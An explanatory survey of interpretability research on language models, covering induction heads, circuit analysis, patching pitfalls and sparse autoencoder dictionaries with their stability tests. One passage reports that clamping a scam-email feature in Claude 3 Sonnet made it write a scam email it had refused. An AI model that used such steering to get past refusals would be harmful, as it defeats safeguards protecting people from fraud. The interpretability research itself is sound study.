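In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters to find out whether induction heads explain why models predict text better as they read more of it. This ability improved sharply early in training, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The typical probability of the right token had been less than 1.2 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, and it rose to about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the sharp improvement nor induction heads, as expected if the mechanism needs heads in two layers. When the researchers modified the attention mechanism so that one layer was enough, one-layer models developed both.

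In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this improvement. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their larger models, where the evidence was mainly that the same changes occurred together. But they found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also did more abstract things. One attended to the matching words in an English sentence while the model wrote a French or German translation.

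*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the paper's artificial sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

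Induction heads have carried over between models better than the other findings from hand-worked circuits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which they recur across models and sizes. Their behaviour recurs most clearly, since researchers define these heads by what they do. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second mechanism for the same behaviour, based on the positions of tokens. Induction heads can also have different uses. Their best-known use is to promote a token they have found, but in the name circuit their output points to a name that the model should avoid.

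### Chinchilla and multiple-choice questions

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answered exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU collection. Chinchilla chose the correct letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, barely better than guessing.

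The researchers first calculated how much each head and each MLP block directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Together, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of all these components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

The most interesting of these, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and promote it. They depend on earlier heads that bring in information from the text of that answer. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce how these heads choose between the four letters. They suspected that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that the heads would select the second item when B is correct.

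This explanation worked only partly. It held when the prompts had different punctuation or no introduction to the question. But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. When numbers replaced the letters, Chinchilla did poorly and the correct letter heads did not seem to help. The heads apparently use both an item's place in the list and the particular letter that labels it.

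Finding the relevant heads in Chinchilla was an achievement, because the model is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. But the researchers explained only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter. They deliberately did not study how Chinchilla works out which answer is right, and they used six subjects in which it did especially well. Copying in the activations of the 45 components also cannot reveal a whole circuit, because copying in the last stage of a computation can restore an answer without showing how the earlier stages produced it.

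### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They ablated all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to work without them.

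McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on another prompt. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced, including any change caused by later layers.

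Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the correct token's logit. If researchers ablate the layer and later layers then add 1.4 more than usual, the logit falls by only 0.6. Ablation alone would make the layer seem less than a third as important as it is in an ordinary run.

McGrath and colleagues measured something close to this example. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed. Part of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token but lowered it less after the ablation. Nobody knows why models compensate this way, since they never lose a layer in normal use.

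A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers may also mistake a response to their own intervention for part of the normal computation. For example, the backup name movers help explain how GPT-2 small behaves after ablation, but most of them contribute little to an ordinary run.

### An illusion from patching one direction

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in an activation, or a small group of directions called a subspace, hoping to find where a model represents something. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as expected even when it misses the representation the model uses.

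A component's activation might consist of two numbers. The first tracks which name is repeated, but later parts of the model don't use it. They use only the second, which is zero for both prompts. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0), so copying the whole activation from one run to the other has no effect on the output.

Now suppose researchers patch only the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of about one. The clean activation has a component of 0.71 along v and the corrupted one has −0.71, so the patch adds 1.42 × v, or about (1, 1). The result is (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the output. A difference that normally has no effect on the output has activated a pathway that is normally inactive.

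Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that group trained and evaluated its patches. The two groups disagree about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. Makelov and colleagues still see a use for subspace patching, but they ask for further evidence that the patched direction is the one the model uses. In the example, patching the whole activation would have been enough to raise doubts.

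### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers can get very different faithfulness scores for a circuit even when it has the right components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the scores depend heavily on seemingly minor choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They argue that the choice of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform.

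For the name circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of ablated heads with averages from sentences with three different names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, in which one name always appears twice, the replacement activations would still have carried the information that a name was repeated. A circuit might then have scored well without being able to detect the repetition itself. A figure such as 87% therefore means little unless readers know what replaced the missing activations.

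Faithfulness scores can be hard to interpret even within a single study. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, and their faithfulness ranged from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit that scored 3.48 had a logit difference more than three times as large as the model's own.

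### Finding a fact and changing it

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to locate facts in GPT models, and then edited the weights at those locations. Other researchers, including Dai and colleagues in their work on "knowledge neurons", also treated successful edits as confirmation that they had found the right place.

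Hase and colleagues questioned this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit in one layer does not show that the edit had to be made there, that the layer was the best choice, or that edits work better where patching has a stronger effect.

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a layer that plays no part in recalling that Dublin is the capital of Ireland can still be edited to add "Cork" when the prompt mentions Ireland's capital. Causal tracing may correctly identify activations that matter for recalling a fact, but someone who wants to change the fact has to test edits directly.

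### Beyond the original template

Whole circuits and their parts differ in how far these findings extend. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer. But not all of these heads attended to the names, so the larger model seems to do something more complicated. The Chinchilla explanation held less well even within the same model when the researchers changed the letters.

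Smaller mechanisms have generalized better. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) cites Merullo and colleagues' 2024 finding that a model reuses the name circuit in another task, and Feucht and colleagues' 2026 discovery of an addition mechanism that works for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. It also describes a small group of components that track how much of a target length remains. The study searched for text in which the relevant heads were informative, and found the mechanism at work in tasks as different as predicting the end of a tweet and formatting a table. The length information had much the same geometry as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier research had studied how the model decides when to start a new line. These results are better evidence of generality than success on one template, although they concern only one step in each task.

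A template can also hide that a model has several ways of doing the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles through different mechanisms, and existing methods combined the mechanisms into a single circuit. The paper proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. The same problem could affect any circuit found by averaging over many sentences, even if the sentences look alike.

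Researchers can now automate part of the search. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training* describes methods such as edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes) instead of patching every connection in turn. These methods list the important components much faster, but people still have to work out what the components do. Wang and colleagues needed a separate experiment for almost every class of head. For Chinchilla's MLPs, Lieberum and colleagues showed only that most of the important blocks favoured one or two letters. They treated each block as a single unit and suggested that later work divide it into neurons or groups of neurons.

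## Sparse autoencoders: learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in a language model. It learns a list of directions, the *dictionary*, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. Researchers don't have to choose a property first, as they do when training a probe, or a pair of prompts, as they do when patching activations. They hope that each direction corresponds to one feature, and that some of these are features nobody had thought to look for.

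### Rebuilding an activation from a few items

The autoencoder takes in an activation h and produces an approximate copy, ĥ. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary item is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Each item has its own encoder row eᵢ and constant bᵢ. Because of the ReLU, an item is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each item's direction dᵢ by its strength fᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector c:

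ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

This is the sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes, with learned directions in place of the unknown ones. The dictionary usually has many more items than h has numbers, so there are countless ways to rebuild the same vector. A network this wide could even copy its input straight through the middle, as Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out. Training therefore includes a penalty on the total strength of the active items. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

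‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

over many activations. The first term is the error in the copy, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The length ‖dᵢ‖ is there because the network could otherwise halve every strength and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without using fewer items.

Suppose h is (3, 4), c is zero and the dictionary has three items. Their directions are (0.6, 0.8) for French text, (1, 0) for recipes and (0, 1) for legal language. With invented encoder weights, the calculation looks like this:

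| Item | Encoder row | Constant | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Recipes | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Legal language | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. With λ = 1 the penalty is 4.5, so the total is 4.75. Recipes at strength 3 and legal language at strength 4 would rebuild h exactly, but the penalty would be 7. Training therefore favours using French alone. It also favours setting French slightly below its full strength of 5, which would give a total of 5.

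One way to avoid this understatement is to drop the penalty. A *top-k* autoencoder computes all the strengths, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e h + b)

With k = 1, the network in the example could record French at 5 and rebuild h without error. The researcher also chooses exactly how many items are active. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active items, whether it is a full stop or the last word of a complicated argument. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each item a threshold, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

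In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several stronger methods for finding sparse combinations, but chose the autoencoder partly because it is weaker. They worried that a stronger method might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot access. The encoder does much the same kind of calculation as an MLP layer, so the model can probably read anything from an activation that the encoder can.

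### From a number to a name

Training gives each item a direction and a number, but no name. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to work out what an item stands for. Researchers can find the inputs that activate it most strongly, or they can change the model's activations along the item's direction and see how the output changes. A labelling model can automate the first method, using the same explain, simulate and score procedure that OpenAI applied to neurons.

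The labels vary a lot in quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4's labels for the first five items in one of its dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that label did not help predict when the item would be active.

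Labelling a feature well can take a lot of work. Templeton and colleagues examined a feature in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature might have represented Python, typing errors or that particular word. The researchers found that it was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions. It was also active when a program divided by zero or passed invalid input to a function. They labelled it "errors in code", but suspected that other features represent other kinds of error.

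They next tested the label by *clamping*, a form of steering that holds one item at a chosen strength while the model runs. When they clamped the item to three times its highest normal value, Claude produced an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to a large negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. This is better support for the label than a list of examples, because the label predicted an effect that wasn't used to choose it.

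A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can still miss part of what the feature does. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature from Bricken and colleagues' dictionary whose top examples were all uses of the word "God". When active, it made "-zilla" (as in "Godzilla") more likely as the next token, along with "bless", "forbid" and "damn".

Sometimes a feature's label is true but too broad. Bricken and colleagues found three features that were active on Base64 text. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, but they could see no rule for the third until they noticed that the strings it responded to decoded to readable text. A model that labelled all three "Base64" would have been correct but would have missed how they differ.

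Researchers also find it easier to check whether an item's label fits the text that activates it than whether the item is active on all text that fits the label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of four items, which they had chosen for their simple meanings, and the strong activations nearly always matched the labels. They had no comparable test of whether each item was active whenever its concept appeared, because that would require an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

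### The first language model dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They compared their dictionary items with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, while independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. GPT-4's labels scored higher on average for the dictionary items, especially in the early layers, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

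They also returned to the task of choosing the right name, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. They changed one of the names in a sentence, recorded how strongly each dictionary item was active, and copied some of those strengths into a run on the original sentence. Copying a few dictionary items moved the model's predictions closer to those for the changed sentence than copying the same number of PCA directions did. The items therefore isolated this behaviour better than PCA did, but researchers already knew where to look for it.

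Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, had first tried to build language models without superposition by forcing the neurons to be active very rarely. The neurons still mixed concepts, because mixing can improve predictions even in a model with a single neuron, where directions cannot overlap. Suppose that neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty but has to guess among the other three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

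"Towards Monosemanticity" turned instead to a sparse autoencoder, and tested it on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion MLP activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096.

One feature in the dictionary responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix for "the", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. Nobody would have found this feature by looking at neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The neuron that most closely matched the feature's activity responded to a mixture of foreign languages.

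To find out how typical this was, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored dictionary items and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged examples from the whole range of activation, which avoids much of the illusion that top examples had created in BERT. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for dictionary items and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. He judged only 162 items and neurons, and he had a stake in the result, but Claude's automated scores were also higher for dictionary items.

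The researchers ran two more checks to test whether the patterns came from the text and not from the model. First, they shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. It contained many items for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. Second, they trained another model from a different random start. The typical item correlated at 0.72 with its counterpart in the second model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The learned items therefore depend on what training does to a model, and many recur in a second training run. The second check was a mild test, however, because the two models had the same design and training data.

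### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through it. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on any token. Many items were "dead", meaning that they were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

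| Items in the dictionary | Share dead | Items left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The best-known feature comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some of its weaker ones were on other bridges and tourist attractions. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on activations from text.

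When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The demonstration made the method famous, but Grindrod cautions that steering like this pushes features to levels they would not usually reach and often breaks the model. The demonstration shows that the feature's direction can influence Claude's output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

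A less famous experiment better shows what the method added. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its input, and Claude claimed to have done so. They looked at which features were active just before the answer and noticed one that was most active on text about people facing dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The feature's name, "internal conflict", comes from stories about people, so it does not establish that Claude was conflicted. But the researchers say they might not have predicted that this feature would be active, and they would have had to think of it first to look for it with a probe.

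They also built directions from contrasting prompts, using only the few examples with which they had found each dictionary item, and compared these directions with the items. They could not interpret any of the directions from the examples that activated them most strongly, and most of the directions failed to steer Claude as intended. This was a weak version of the older method, and the researchers say the result does not count against probes trained on more data. A dictionary's practical advantage is that it only has to be trained once, and researchers can then search millions of directions with a prompt or two.

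The dictionary included features for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and scam emails. Clamping the scam email feature made Claude write a scam email that it had refused to write. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of such features, since a model that has read about lying will represent lying whether or not it lies. They consider it more informative to ask when these features are active.

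They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and Claude 3 Opus's explanations predicted the features' activations much better than the neurons'. For 82% of the features, no neuron in an earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3, so the dictionary was not simply a copy of the neurons. The 2026 studies of Qwen's neurons make the first comparison look less decisive, since the neurons' low scores may partly reflect a weak explainer.

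### GPT-4 and Gemma

Two weeks after Anthropic's report, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million items on activations from GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder captured a great deal, but it failed to rebuild much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model.

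Claude and GPT-4 were closed models, so outsiders could not repeat most of this work. Later in 2024 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders covering every layer of two small versions of its open model Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Researchers without a large computing budget could now study dictionaries without training them themselves. Many later tests of whether the items are stable and useful relied on Gemma Scope.

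### What the dictionaries left out

The teams that built these dictionaries reported that they lose some of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with rebuilt ones, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. The probability it typically gave to the right token therefore fell from 4% to 2.5%. Bricken and colleagues found that their main dictionary for the one-layer model preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and their largest preserved 94.5%. They advise taking both figures with "a significant grain of salt", because they expect each further gain to require more and more dictionary items. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so up to 35% could be missing.

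The dictionaries also lacked items for some concepts that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found items for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own item depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live items to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model may represent a rare concept by combining common ones. For example, items for large non-capital cities and for New York State would together identify New York City. But someone who searches the dictionary for a rare and dangerous concept may find no item for it, even though the model represents it.

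Larger dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. The encoder and decoder would each need a million vectors of 10,000 numbers, or 20 billion parameters in total. Since rare features also require a lot of training text, they thought the autoencoder might end up needing more compute than the model it was meant to explain. They also estimated that checking the labels by having a language model simulate 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

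The hardest limit to overcome is that nobody can measure whether a dictionary is right. Training minimises a combination of error and penalty, but a low value is only a rough sign that the items will be interpretable, and researchers choose λ themselves. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether the autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them, so they relied partly on reading the items and judging whether they made sense.

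The number of items chosen for the dictionary also affects which concepts appear. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one item for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw the same *feature splitting* in their one-layer model, and conjecture that there is an ideal set of features which smaller dictionaries summarise. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty to look for a sign of a correct level of detail. The error rose smoothly as the dictionary used fewer items per activation, without the sharp rise they might have expected if there were a correct level. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

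## Do sparse autoencoder features hold up? Tests of stability, meaning and use

If the items in a dictionary are the features a language model really uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Bricken and colleagues saw encouraging signs of this in their one-layer model. Paulo and Belrose ran a stricter test on larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) and found that most of the features did not reappear.

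### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both autoencoders saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights.

Dictionary items have no natural order, so item 5 in one dictionary might correspond to item 20,000 in the other. The researchers therefore paired the items one to one so that the average similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, was as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if matching the encoder rows and matching the decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is well above what chance would produce. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only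 about 0.15.

The two dictionaries shared 42% of their items. When the researchers trained seven more, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 items for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries overlapped less, when they should overlap more if they were converging on a complete list.

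Unshared items had worse labels on average, but some had very good ones. One such item responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The item paired with it in the second dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no sign that the first item existed.

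Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which kinds of features fail to reappear from one autoencoder to another. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time.

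Deleting the unstable items from the rebuilt activations made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse. Deleting stable items did much more damage, even though the researchers deleted only a quarter as many because stable items are active more often. Unstable items also tended to respond to superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable items. GPT-5 could tell stable items from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

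Many unstable items may be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model represents a group of related properties in a plane within its activation space. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane. But each arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest arrow in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no items there.

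Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable items from different runs occupied much the same region of the space. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data. In a 32-dimensional space, they gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time, while items for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable item in a real model has this cause.

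The instability is therefore less of a problem for rebuilding activations than for counting or naming features. With more training, the share of unstable items fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The older type of autoencoder, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed number of active items, had almost no unstable items but accounted for only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the top-k version.

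A feature that appears in every autoencoder still may not be a unit of the model's own computation. The autoencoders are all trained to use few features at a time, which may lead them all to combine things that the model represents separately.

### No dictionary size is the right one

Bricken and colleagues had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the items in such a dictionary would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested the last two conditions on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items.

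The test of completeness added items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some items brought the rebuilt activations closer to the originals, which meant they supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made the rebuilt activations worse, because the smaller dictionary already had that information and it was now counted twice. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. In all, 657 of the 1,536 items had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

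Small dictionaries leave things out, but large ones have a different problem in that they can merge features that could be described separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six items are enough to describe any coloured shape. A larger dictionary may instead have nine items, one for each combination, because it can then describe a blue square with one active item instead of two.

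The sparsity penalty favors combining properties into one item. Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). Rebuilding it from separate items takes a strength of 1 for each, giving a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" item with the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it just as well, with a strength and penalty of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore scores better with the combined item, even though that item hides the two properties the model uses.

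To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. The new autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four items in its own dictionary, which had only 2,304. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into items for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

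Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original item out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so an Einstein item may well also contain something specific to Einstein. The study covered only two small models and no dictionaries as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. That is sensible, but it means giving up the idea that the dictionary lists what is in the model.

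### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such models cannot predict text, so they have no learned features to find.

A language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen items from each autoencoder. To score a label, another run of the model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether those tokens activated the item. In Pythia-6.9b, the largest model tested, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained version. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

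The control suggests why a random model can do so well. If "Monday" starts from the same embedding each time, even random layers turn it into fairly similar vectors. An autoencoder can then learn an item for "Monday", which is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that items from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

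Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model, and the trained version scored better than the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Their result shows that a high average label score is poor evidence that autoencoders have found learned features in trained models, though they stress that it does not show that autoencoders fail to find them.

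Stability is a better test here than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable items disappeared, but the labels could still score highly.

### Dictionaries that barely move from random

Heap and colleagues used a random language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn.

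The first test used synthetic data, for which the true features were known. It packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. The autoencoders had the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time. They accounted for 71% of the variation, normally a respectable result, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best, top-k, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

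These percentages may not carry over to real models, which may pack their features less tightly. But the features could be recovered, since the top-k design found 99.9% of them when all were equally common. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered three of 3,200 features but still accounted for about 67% of the variation, which shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong features.

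For real activations, from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder's rows. In the mildest version, the decoder's directions could move during training, but only while their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the main comparisons for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters:

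| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single item | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test copies some of the item strengths for one word, such as "Tokyo", into the activation for another, such as "Paris". After a perfect edit, the model would output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

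The mildest restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. The dictionary has more than 73,000 items, so many small turns could improve it substantially, and this version's encoder was also free to learn. Training does contribute something, because the stricter versions were worse at rebuilding activations, with scores of 0.58 and 0.60, and their editing scores were also lower, at roughly 0.6.

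Still, the strict versions did better than one might expect from a dictionary with random parts. With completely random directions, a single item could detect a concept with 70% accuracy, the same as for an ordinary autoencoder at that setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of items, since a few among tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. But in earlier studies, these tests were a large part of the evidence that the items were meaningful.

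### Silent where the label applies

Even a feature with a good label may fail to activate on text that the label fits. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words. Spelling is convenient for this because it is clear which words start with S.

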